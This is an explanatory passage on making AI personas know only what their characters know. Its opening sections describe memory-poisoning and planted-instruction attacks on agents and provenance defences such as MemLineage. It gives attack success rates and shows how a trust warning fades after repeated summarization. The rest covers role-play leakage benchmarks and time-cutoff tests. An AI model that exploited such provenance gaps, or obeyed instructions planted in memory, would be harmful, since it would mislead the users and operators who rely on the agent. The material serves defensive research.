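Xu and colleagues propose a design in which the model writes only the text of a memory. The platform records its source, level of trust, history of changes, risk labels and whether it derives from outside material. A statement in the text that the user confirmed something has no authority unless the platform logged the confirmation. A conclusion drawn from several sources gets no more authority than the least trusted of them, unless the platform has recorded a specific exception. Before a risky action, a fixed program checks the fields the platform filled in and ignores the memory's text.

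An undefended agent carried out 49.0% of the malicious actions in a test on 96 malicious and 24 legitimate AgentDojo cases, with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B. With the defence, it carried out all of the legitimate actions and none of the malicious ones. The rule guarantees that no malicious action is carried out as long as the platform's fields are correct, so the zero is less impressive than it looks.

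The tests that removed or corrupted part of the system are more informative. When the origin appeared only as a readable note in the memory's text and no program checked it, agents with memories from Qwen2.5-3B still carried out 96.7% of the malicious actions in a set of invented scenarios. Forging 10% of the confirmations let through 8.8% of attacks. With 20% of the provenance missing, no attack succeeded, but the success rate on legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. Similarly, false entries in a persona's memory would cause leaks, and missing entries would cause omissions if the program treated anything without a source as unknown to the persona.

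Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, add links between memories. Each entry contains its writer, the time, a trust level, and digital fingerprints of the original data and of the prompt in use when the program wrote it. It also lists the parent memories behind it, each with a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly it influenced the new one. A cryptographic signature covers the whole entry, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a derived entry c gets its level from its parents p:

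trust(c) = max over p of [w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

The bracket is 1 if the weight w exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. An entry is therefore as suspect as the most suspect parent that strongly influenced it.

The weakness appears when a program summarizes summaries. Ouyang and Hou work through a case in which the confidence of the judge that assigns the weights falls at each step. The first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times the one before, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216. With a threshold of 0.3, the warning survives four rounds and disappears at the fifth, after which the memory counts as trusted. A cruder method gives full weight to everything in the model's input. It never loses the warning, but it also marks memories that the suspect source did not influence.

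In a scripted test with three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The trials with live models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the 95% interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%. GPT-5.4-mini took it in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

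MemLineage wrongly treats a derived memory as trusted if the program doesn't declare the memory's untrusted parent and there is no recent retrieval from which to infer it. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories without parents, but it also blocks legitimate reminders that a user entered directly. In the mystery game, a similar failure would occur if a summary of Ada's week were written with Ben's record in the input but linked only to her own entries. Ben's sighting would then look like something Ada had learned for herself.

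Both designs protect agents from planted instructions, and neither has a field for whether anyone understood a fact or whom they have repeated it to. Their links would still help with personas. A summary saying that Ada suspects Cleo could link to the constable's statement and to Ben's, so that if Ben corrected his, the program could find the summary. MemLineage also keeps deleted entries in its log, with a marker giving the reason for the deletion, which would suit a withdrawn statement like Ben's. Labels that restrict where data may flow need the same kind of links, because a summary can inherit a restriction only from sources the program has recorded.

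### What no log captures

A log of every word Ben typed can still leave out what Ada understood from them. If he writes that Cleo was in the house "as usual", one listener might take that as a hint while another doesn't. The program could record that Ada suspects Ben of hiding something, with low confidence, but that would be an interpretation, and someone has to decide whether it fits her. A transcript of speech leaves out even more, usually including tone of voice and the pause before an answer.

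The record of the listener has the same gap. El Haj suggests that people may remember telling someone something because of how that person reacted, for instance with obvious excitement. A field containing only the cook's name would leave out that she dropped a plate when Ada mentioned Cleo, which Ada would be unlikely to forget.

The log also contains things that Ada should have forgotten by now, such as where Cleo keeps her spare key. It is better to keep the entry, because the operator may need it to check what Ada said at the time, but to leave it out of the model's input when the model writes as Ada. However, the log has no field for the date on which she forgot.

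The memory experiments suggest that different parts of a memory fail separately. In Gopie and MacLeod's experiment, the students who did the telling recognized 95% of the facts but often confused whom they had told. Ada might therefore remember a story well and still ask the player whether she has told it before. But the students took their test in the same session, so their results are a poor guide to what she would remember after a year.

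## Can a language model hold back information that is in front of it?

An operator that has recorded what Ada learned still has to get the model to write Ada using only that knowledge. The easiest way is to give the model the whole scene, mark the parts Ada missed, and rely on it to leave them out. That works only if a model can read a fact and then write as someone who doesn't know it. Zhang tested this in October 2026 with 480 short scenes.

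### Subtracting lucky guesses

A character who names the right hiding place may have guessed, so Zhang wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In one version, Alex says a glove is in the church, and a flag in the game's data marks his words as inaudible to Mira. In the other, he says a broom is in the stairwell. A companion then asks Mira what information she got about the item and its location.

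A program gives each reply two scores. I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own version, and I(foil) is 1 if it names the object or place from the twin. Otherwise each is 0. Net use is the average over all replies of:

I(target) − I(foil)

If the model ignores Alex and always has Mira guess the church, it scores 1 in the glove version and −1 in the broom version, which average to zero. If Mira always names what Alex said and never what he said in the twin, net use is 100 percentage points.

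When Qwen3.5-9B wrote as Mira, it had her say she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, although he wasn't speaking to her. In the twin scene, it had her report the broom in the stairwell. In a separate call, the same model correctly answered that Mira had not heard him.

In 773 of 782 cases, human annotators agreed with the program about whether a reply used the hidden fact. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, the hidden object or place came up in only 0.3% of replies.

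### Most open-weight models leak

Zhang's main tests used 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, of at most 40 billion parameters each. The first study used characters from a role-playing game. Some speech was in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which were not on the character's list of languages, and some was in English but flagged as inaudible. Net use was 67 points for speech the character could not understand and 72 points for speech it could not hear. Every model scored above 45 points on both.

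A model could use the secret even when the companion did not ask for it. With foreign speech, net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

Misreading the scene explains little of this. Zhang also asked the models, outside the role, whether the character could understand the speech. Ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes, and in the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was 68 points. Two models often misread the flag for inaudible speech, so some of their leaks in those scenes were misunderstandings. Other replies contradicted themselves. One character mentioned an envelope, said "I can't understand a word they're saying", and then added that it was something about the parking lot.

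Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 14 points with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points with 9 billion, perhaps because the smallest model was less able to use what it read.

A second study used invented characters and four kinds of hidden information. Net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 72 for private messages, 61 for hidden actions and 36 for foreign speech. For four of the models, the study also measured net use after four neutral exchanges, and it was still between 51 and 71 points. When these four models took the search test mentioned earlier, moving the hidden object from one place to the other made a difference of 49 to 63 points in how often characters chose the first place.

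For most of these models, then, a note saying that Ada did not hear Ben would be poor protection.

### Most proprietary models comply, at least in speech

Five proprietary models rarely leaked. In the first study's core tests, their net use was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, 5 points for Claude Opus 5.5, and 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with foreign speech leaking at 26 points when the scene listed only the character's languages and at 36 points when it included an explicit flag that the character had not understood. These runs used the lowest reasoning setting, which limits how much text the model writes to itself before replying. At a high setting, leakage in the languages-only condition fell from 26 points to 3, and the character still used every fact it was allowed to.

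More reasoning did not help most of the open-weight models. Across seven of them, net use of foreign speech stayed about the same. Net use of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because one model, Qwen3.8-27B, dropped from 73 points to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, rising from 63 to 89 points. Its reasoning sometimes included the fact that the character did not understand the language, but its reply still revealed where the wallet was.

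Size does not explain the proprietary models' success either, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked at 71 and 78 points. Zhang asked the proprietary models only what the others had said. Their characters kept the secret in conversation, but they might still have acted on it if Zhang had let them choose where to search.

### A change of layout can bring the leak back

Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, leaked unheard speech at 51 and 60 points in the first study but at only 4 and 9 in the second, although the character's situation was the same. To find out why, Zhang started from the second study's prompts and replaced one feature at a time with its counterpart from the first.

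Changing only the layout of the scene's data raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to 62 points. The layout barely affected Qwen3.8-27B's score, but changing only the description of the character raised it from 9 to 68. On 96 new scenes, the same changes raised Gemma's score from 0 to 96 and Qwen's from 6 to 72.

Zhang then changed the layout, the character description, the general instructions and the question all at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. Changing only the layout or only the character description had no effect on Gemini, so a developer who tested those two changes separately would have concluded that both were safe.

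If the developer of a mystery game tests the character Ada thoroughly and then gives her a longer biography, or reorganizes the file that lists who was in which room, the earlier tests may no longer apply.

### Stating what someone knows and using it

Even when it is not playing a persona, a model can describe the limits of what someone knows and then fail to respect them. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks a piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

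| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is much worse than guessing. It judged people like Mary as if they knew what the reader knows, even though it could identify that they did not.

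Gu and colleagues found that models did much better when the prompt included the question about awareness and the model's own answer to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on predicting what people would do and from 25% to 84% on judging their behaviour. GPT-4o rose to 83% on prediction but only to 42% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was unreliable because the model could reason from facts the character didn't know. In one story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o took the snake into account and predicted that a neighbour, who could see only the toolbox, would keep away and call animal control.

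The improvement from reminders suggests that models often have the relevant ability but fail to use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested this on three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B recognized what people knew in 99% of the same stories but predicted their actions in only 29%, and a reminder raised the second figure to 63%. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 88% on recognizing knowledge and 39% on predicting actions, so the size of the gap seems to depend on how the tester asks the questions.

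Reminders have limits, though. DynToM, another of the tests, follows people whose beliefs and feelings change from scene to scene. Even when Saxena and colleagues gave the models a correct table of everyone's mental states, the best of the three answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Likewise, a small model could give an operator wrong answers even with perfect records of Ada's week in its input.

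### The human curse of knowledge

Zhang takes the name "curse of knowledge" from psychology, where it means that people have difficulty ignoring what they know when they reason about someone who knows less. In a 2007 experiment, the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told adults about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers, so a red one stands where the blue one was. The participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container.

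Vicki has no reason to think that the violin has moved. Participants who were told only that Denise had put it in another container gave, on average, a 23% chance that Vicki would look in the red one first. Those who knew it was in the red container gave 34%. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' own knowledge can distort their judgment of what someone else believes.

Later experiments found a smaller effect. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven versions of the experiment, with nearly 3,000 people in the three main conditions. They estimated a standardized effect of 0.20, less than half the original 0.47. Pooling their group averages gives a difference of about 5 percentage points, compared with Birch and Bloom's 11. They also doubted that the experiment measured only the influence of people's own knowledge, since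 keeping two versions of events in mind may itself be difficult.

Studies with another test, the Sandbox Task, raise the same doubt. *How robust are egocentric and altercentric interference effects in social cognition?* describes an experiment in which people made equally large errors when predicting where an inaccurate film would show an object and where a mistaken person would look for it. Knowing the truth may therefore interfere with thinking about any false version of events, not just about other minds. The paper's own experiments added to a series of failed replications.

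The human effect is small and somewhat disputed, while most of the open-weight models stated the secret outright. The two results are hard to compare directly, because Birch and Bloom's participants predicted what Vicki would do rather than speaking as her, and Zhang did not give the role-playing scenes to people. Still, Birch and Bloom's participants gave the blue container the highest chance even when they knew where the violin was.

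### Why do models use what the character lacks?

Zhang suggests that models may have learned from fiction to leak information. Novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what the characters failed to notice, so continuing a scene with full knowledge of it is a familiar task for a model. If models play a character the way a novelist writes one, they should leak about as much when asked to act as the scene's author and write the character's line as they do in role-play. Leakage was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech when models wrote as the author, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play. But this is weak evidence, because we would expect the same result if models tend to use whatever is in their input.

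An older experiment comes closer to showing that such a habit can be taught. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, had models write conversations in which two strangers at a party look for a mutual friend. When one model wrote both sides and could see both lists of friends, the friend's name came up on average 13% of the way into the conversation. When each speaker could see only their own list, it came up 39% of the way in. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 further on more than 1,200 conversations written by a model that could see everything. When the retrained model played one stranger with one list, it copied those conversations by naming people straight away, which no longer worked because it could not see the other list.

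A second explanation is that telling a model to avoid something brings it to mind, just as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that telling language models not to mention something can backfire, and more so when longer or related text follows the instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers could detect a forbidden concept even when the model avoided the word, and the model's text stayed measurably closer to the concept. Ada might likewise avoid mentioning Ben's sighting but keep turning the conversation towards Cleo, which a keyword search would miss.

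This cannot be the whole explanation, because several proprietary models had the same hidden facts in their input and almost never mentioned them. It is also unsurprising that a concept leaves traces inside a model when the concept is in the model's instructions.

Characters also leaked much more when a companion asked what the others had said. Models are trained to answer questions, so a secret that answers the question is hard to leave out. Changing only the wording of the question raised net use of speech the character hadn't heard from 31 to 100 points for Falcon-H1-34B and from 60 to 100 for Seed-OSS-36B.

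None of this explains why the layout affects Gemma-4-31B so much and the character description affects Qwen3.8-27B so much. Most likely, these models learned to respect the boundary in some formats and did not generalize this to others. Zhang measured only what the models wrote, so the experiments cannot show how this happens inside them.

### Keeping the fact out of the input

Zhang also compared several remedies, using six open-weight models and 48 scenes. The figures here are averages over the four kinds of hidden information.

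| What the model received | Net use of hidden facts | Replies using permitted facts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole scene | 48 points | 89% |
| The whole scene and a rule in plain words | 31 points | 96% |
| The scene after the model had filtered it | 19 points | 73% |
| The scene without the hidden events | 0 points | 87% |
| The persona view | 0 points | 87% |

Stating a rule is easy, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. In this comparison the rule had no effect on foreign speech, and in another test a similar rule made characters withhold some facts they were allowed to use.

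Having the model filter the scene itself worked well for foreign speech and private messages, but it also led to the omissions described earlier. For unheard speech, it lowered net use only from 57 points to 48.

In a gentler version, the model first lists what the character can notice and understand at that moment, then bases its reply on that list. In the first study, this cut net use by 65% and reduced permitted use by only 2 points. The method depends on the list containing no hidden facts. Four models wrote clean lists and then leaked almost nothing, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden facts in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. An operator would have to check each list before letting the model answer from it.

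With the persona view, which Zhang calls the "character view", the model doesn't have to hold anything back. A program reads the access data and builds an input containing only what the character could perceive. It replaces each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across all 11 models, this cut average net use from 60.7 points to zero, while permitted use rose by 0.6 points. In the four models that took the search test, hidden facts also stopped influencing where the characters searched.

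The zero is close to guaranteed, since a model can hardly repeat a fact that is not in its input. The more informative result is that the characters kept using the facts they were allowed to. In the four models Zhang checked, characters mentioned the observable part of an event in 100% of replies with the persona view, compared with 32% when hidden events were simply deleted. For example, if Ada watches Ben post a letter, she should remember that he posted it but not know what it says.

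*Staying In Character* (2026) describes a memory system built on the same principle. It gives a character from a novel only the facts within that character's perspective. This kind of filter cannot remove what a model learned in training.

Zhang's scenes are also easier than a real game. They are short and contain one hidden fact each, so the results do not show what happens in a long story with a large cast. The persona view also depends on correct access data. A game program can usually supply these data because it moved the characters between rooms, but an operator with only a transcript must work out who heard what.

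Models used to be very bad at this. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tested them on conversations that people leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes for coffee while Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. People got all the questions about a piece of information right 87.5% of the time, while the best result for a general-purpose model was GPT-4's 26.6%. When models listed who knew something, they wrongly included people who had been away more often than they left out people who had been there.

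More recent models do better but still make many mistakes. *ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) used a version of the test that pairs a fact someone heard with one the same person missed, and asked whether the person had access to each. Kimi K3, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 73% of the questions correctly and got both questions in a pair right 50% of the time.

If an operator used a model with that error rate to build persona views, many of the views would be wrong. The program might wrongly place Ada in the room when Ben described what he saw. Her input would then include his account as something she had heard, and the model would be following its instructions correctly when it had her repeat it.

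## Can a language model play someone who knows less than it was trained on?

A persona view can hide Ben's sighting from Ada, but if the mystery is set in 1925, it cannot hide the Second World War from her, because that knowledge is in the model's weights. The operator can only try to stop the model from using it.

Deleting the knowledge from the weights would not solve this in general because, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *TEMPO*, the same fact may be legitimate evidence for one cut-off date and a violation for another. If Ada lives in 1925 and her granddaughter in 1975, the same weights have to supply knowledge of the Second World War for the granddaughter but not for Ada.

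Most researchers have therefore studied whether a model can withhold knowledge that its character lacks. An early test, *TimeChara* (Ahn and colleagues, 2024), checked for "point-in-time" errors, in which a character has knowledge from later in the story.

### Recognizing a limit and answering anyway

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 40 real and fictional characters. One set of questions asked whether the character knew of something. William Shakespeare, for example, should say he doesn't know Beth Harmon, a chess prodigy in a modern television drama. In a separate run, the model chose among five answers to a factual question, such as who taught Beth Harmon to play chess. Shakespeare should choose "I cannot answer that question".

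| Model | Recognized the limit | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% |

GPT-5.5 had trouble mainly with questions about named people and characters. It recognized the limit but answered anyway in 87.8% of those cases, compared with only 4.5% of cases about modern things such as smartphones. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about a particular person are harder to suppress than general concepts. The questions also differ in whether the model is likely to have a stored answer. It has none when Shakespeare is asked about his habits, such as what he does when his smartphone battery dies, but it may well have one for who taught Beth Harmon. Across all the questions about named people and characters, GPT-5.5 recognized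 the limit but gave the correct fact anyway in 519 cases. When it played the person each of those questions was about, it answered 510 of them correctly.

GPT-4o declined 10.4% of the factual questions about named people and characters. When it first had to say, in the same conversation, whether the character it was playing knew the person, it declined 80.6%. Han and colleagues caution that it may have been staying consistent with its earlier answer of "No". The test also cannot show when a model withholds something its character would know, because declining is always the correct response.

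### Errors a character should and shouldn't understand

RoleKE-Bench tests for both kinds of mistake. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 990 questions, each containing one error, for nine well-known characters. The character should be able to correct half of the errors. For example, Isaac Newton received his degree in 1665, so he should object to a question that says 1663. The other half involve things the character could not have heard of. One question asks Martin Luther King whether he is the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. Llama-3-8B, playing King, correctly answered that he was not, but King should have been puzzled by the question.

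Among the 17 models without built-in reasoning, the best result was 44% on the errors a character should correct and 65% on the things it could not know. Five models designed for role-play did no better than the general-purpose ones. Most of the 21 models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do.

Giving GPT-3.5 four examples of good replies raised its score on unknowable things from 25% to 61% but hardly changed its score on correctable errors. Looking up passages about the character's life raised the score on correctable errors from 24% to 47% but barely helped with unknowable things. This makes sense, because a biography can include the date Newton graduated but doesn't show how a man of his time would react to the word "Python". With both methods, the model scored 64% on correctable errors and 82% on unknowable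 things.

### Characters who know what happened after they died

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about American presidents. For example, a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, should not be able to name the 41st president.

Llama-3.1-8B declined only 18.7% of the questions about the years after a character's death, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 9.6%. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-nano each declined under 3% of them. Llama often declined and then answered anyway. In one reply, its Marie Curie said she didn't know who the 46th president was, asked her husband, and reported that it was Joe Biden.

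Playing a role didn't stop the models from revealing facts their characters shouldn't know, and it also made their answers less accurate, including on some facts the characters should have known. Without a role, all four models named every president correctly. In character, Llama was right in 92% of the replies where it didn't decline, and Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano also lost about 8 points.

To stop answering at the right year, a model has to compare the date of the event with the date of the character's death. Bai and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activity to test whether it represented the character as dead or alive. The classifiers were right nearly 100% of the time when the prompt asked for information about the person, but only about 85% of the time when it told the model to play that person. They were also less accurate for years close to the death. This fits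 the behaviour of Llama and Claude, which declined to answer gradually more often as the years passed instead of stopping at the character's death. However, a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

The instructions may also have encouraged the leaks. They told the model to play the role and output only the answer, without saying that the character's knowledge ended at death. Bai and colleagues accept that some users might want Monroe to discuss later presidents.

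### Asking a model to forget everything after a date

A clearer instruction is to ignore anything after a given date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this on three models. It worked for 82.5% of direct questions about facts and 70.0% of questions about words whose meanings had changed, but for only 19.2% of questions where a later event had affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a 2018 cut-off should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic, which nobody has mentioned.

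DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, scored about 70% on these indirect questions, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that an ordinary prompt to think step by step cut GPT-4o's success on these questions from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the model recalled later events while reasoning.

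Their own method has the model restate its cut-off and then briefly recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions about whether a historical event had happened, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. The right answer was always no, because every event came in or after the cut-off year, so a model that had only become more likely to say no would also have improved. On the indirect questions, where saying no more often would not help, the method raised Llama's score from 39.0% to 58.6%.

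A model told to ignore later events can still be influenced by them, even if it never mentions them. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. The models had probably seen the outcomes of some questions in training, while the other outcomes came too late for any of the models to have seen. If the instruction had worked, the models should have forecast both groups about equally well, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance between them.

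The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They scored each forecast with (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions that neither model's training data could have covered.

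About 98% of the written reasoning didn't mention anything after the cut-off. The models trained to reason mentioned later events less often but had larger gaps. Suppose a player asks Ada in 1925 who will win the next election. She might give sensible reasons from that year's newspapers and still pick the right candidate more often than someone with only 1925 knowledge would, and a reader couldn't tell from her reasons that she was drawing on later knowledge.

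Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found a similar gap between what a model said it knew and what it could answer. They asked GPT-5 to predict past inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. When told to answer as of an earlier date, it claimed to know the outcome in 1% of replies, down from 39%, but its accuracy barely changed. The test required it to choose a value every time, whereas a persona in conversation could decline to guess.

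### Students who understand the lesson too well

Trainee teachers sometimes practise on simulated pupils, who have to make a particular pupil's mistakes consistently. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger. A model playing her has to answer 25 for 52 − 37, even though it can work out the correct answer, 15.

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. They chose conversations with at least one error in the pupil's assigned knowledge, so the results do not show how common such errors are. Depending on the lesson, 37% to 67% of the errors came from the pupil using knowledge or methods beyond its assigned level. Another 8% to 12% came from the pupil noticing its own misconception or learning from the teacher when it was supposed to stay confused.

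They then repeated the teacher's question in situations where a pupil had shown too much competence. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat made a similar error 61.7% of the time when given only the question, and 70.0% to 90.0% of the time when also given the earlier conversation, depending on how they supplied it. The high rates are unsurprising because the same model had produced the original errors, but most of the other models also did worse with the conversation than without it. More capable models generally did better. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made it slightly worse in conversation.

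Teachers want the pupil to improve, and a model's usual training pushes it towards correct answers, so each explanation from the teacher makes the model more likely to drop the misconception.

### Training a persona's beliefs into the model

Fine-tuning goes beyond instructions by training an existing model further on chosen examples. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning changes what a model treats as true. One of the personas was Charles Darwin in 1882, who denies knowing about DNA.

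They compared false statements Darwin would have believed, such as that an invisible substance called the aether carries light, with ones he would have rejected, such as that the Sun goes round the Earth. According to classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, ordinary fine-tuning barely moved the aether claim towards "true". When a user said that many experts disagreed, the model, speaking as Darwin, largely withdrew the claim and explained that he was no physicist. The real Darwin might have said the same, but across many statements the fine-tuned models defended such beliefs only slightly more often than the original model did.

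A more thorough method, Open Character Training, went further in Llama-3.3-70B, raising the internal scores of falsehoods the persona believed and lowering those of modern truths it would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their classifiers may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it.

Light training mostly changes what the persona says, while deeper training may change what the model treats as true. Deeper training seems better for a Darwin persona, but it is a problem for an operator with many personas. If it makes the model less likely to treat continental drift as true, the model may do worse as a modern geologist, so the operator might need a separate version of the model for each persona.

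Such changes are better suited to simulating a single pupil. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes making a model forget material so that a human student can teach it again. Zhang and Stadie instead train the model to choose its evidence according to the date, so one model can be used for many dates. Their method first penalizes claims from after the cut-off, and rewards good predictions only once those claims have disappeared. But given Li and colleagues' results, the absence of such claims is weak evidence that later knowledge has stopped affecting the predictions.

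### Models that have read nothing later

The most direct solution is to train a model only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from about 54 billion tokens (words or word fragments) published between 1700 and 1913. They had to remove modern library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses from the scanned books. Teaching the model to answer questions risked reintroducing modern ideas, so they restricted the example answers used in training to words from the historical source passage and a short list of function words.

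Even careful filtering can let later information through. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cut-off, correctly identified the American president of 1936. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, Talkie's makers also used a language model to judge its answers during training. Such feedback can introduce modern habits of speech.

These models are also less capable. TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a science test, correctly, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Some of this gap is expected, since a model whose knowledge ends in 1913 should fail questions about later discoveries. *Introducing talkie* compares Talkie with a model of the same design, trained with the same computing power on modern web text. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge between them.

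Training on old text helps a model with style, but not enough to make it a convincing speaker. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text were best at assigning high probability to real answers from the period. Commercial models were better at writing their own answers, but no model was fully persuasive.

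In the 1925 mystery, a model trained on text up to 1913 would leave Ada unaware of the First World War, while one trained on text up to 1930 could give her knowledge of events up to five years in her future. Neither would limit her to what one woman might have read. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text, for example, came from books in Harvard's library.

### Knowing too much about everything

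A persona living in the present usually has no cutoff date for what it can know. Suppose the mystery takes place this year and Ben is a gardener who left school at sixteen. He might know how inheritance tax works, how a clock escapement works, or what a Latin motto means, but he is unlikely to know all three. If people like him had an independent 50% chance of answering each of ten such questions, only one in 1,024 would answer all ten. A Ben who answered all ten would therefore seem implausible, even though no single answer would show that the model had used knowledge he lacks.

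*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes knowledge appropriate to a person's age and education as one of the hardest human characteristics to reproduce. Models not yet trained to follow instructions can make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do. A persona can also sound too expert. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which instructors found simulated students too attentive and their language too sophisticated.

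Telling Ben to know less can produce the opposite error. He may claim never to have heard of a mortgage, or make mistakes in simple sums that no adult would make. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both expert shortcuts and random noise. Real ignorance has patterns, and a model may need to be told what they are. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 produced a plausible spread of student programming errors only when researchers gave it descriptions of common errors and how often students made them. Teachers can collect such figures for beginners' programs, but nobody is likely to have them for everything a gardener might discuss.

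*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* suggests using a second model to estimate how likely someone with the persona's background would be to know a fact. If an answer contained the fact, the system would accept it with that probability, and otherwise ask for another answer without the fact. But deciding each fact separately could give the persona an implausible mix of knowledge, because people who know one thing tend to know related things. For example, someone who can explain compound interest can nearly always work out a percentage. The system would also have to record each decision, so that the persona doesn't later explain something it had said it didn't know.

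## How much does a separate memory for each persona solve?

An operator can't easily give every persona its own model weights, but it can keep what Ada and Ben learn during the game in separate memories. When the model writes as Ada, the program supplies her script and memory and none of Ben's. Zhang's persona views did this for single scenes. Keeping the personas' knowledge separate is harder in a game that lasts for weeks, because the program also summarizes memories, searches them and plans from them, and each of these steps can mix one persona's facts with another's.

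### What separation should guarantee

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave an exact definition of keeping two groups of users apart, which they called noninterference. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second can observe. To test this, take the full history of inputs to the system, delete the first group's inputs, and check whether the second group's results change. For Ada and Ben, the requirement is:

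out(Ada, h) = out(Ada, h − Ben)

Here h is everything anyone has told any persona, h − Ben is the same history without what people told only Ben, and out is everything Ada says and does. If Ada's replies are partly random, the two sides need only have the same probability distribution.

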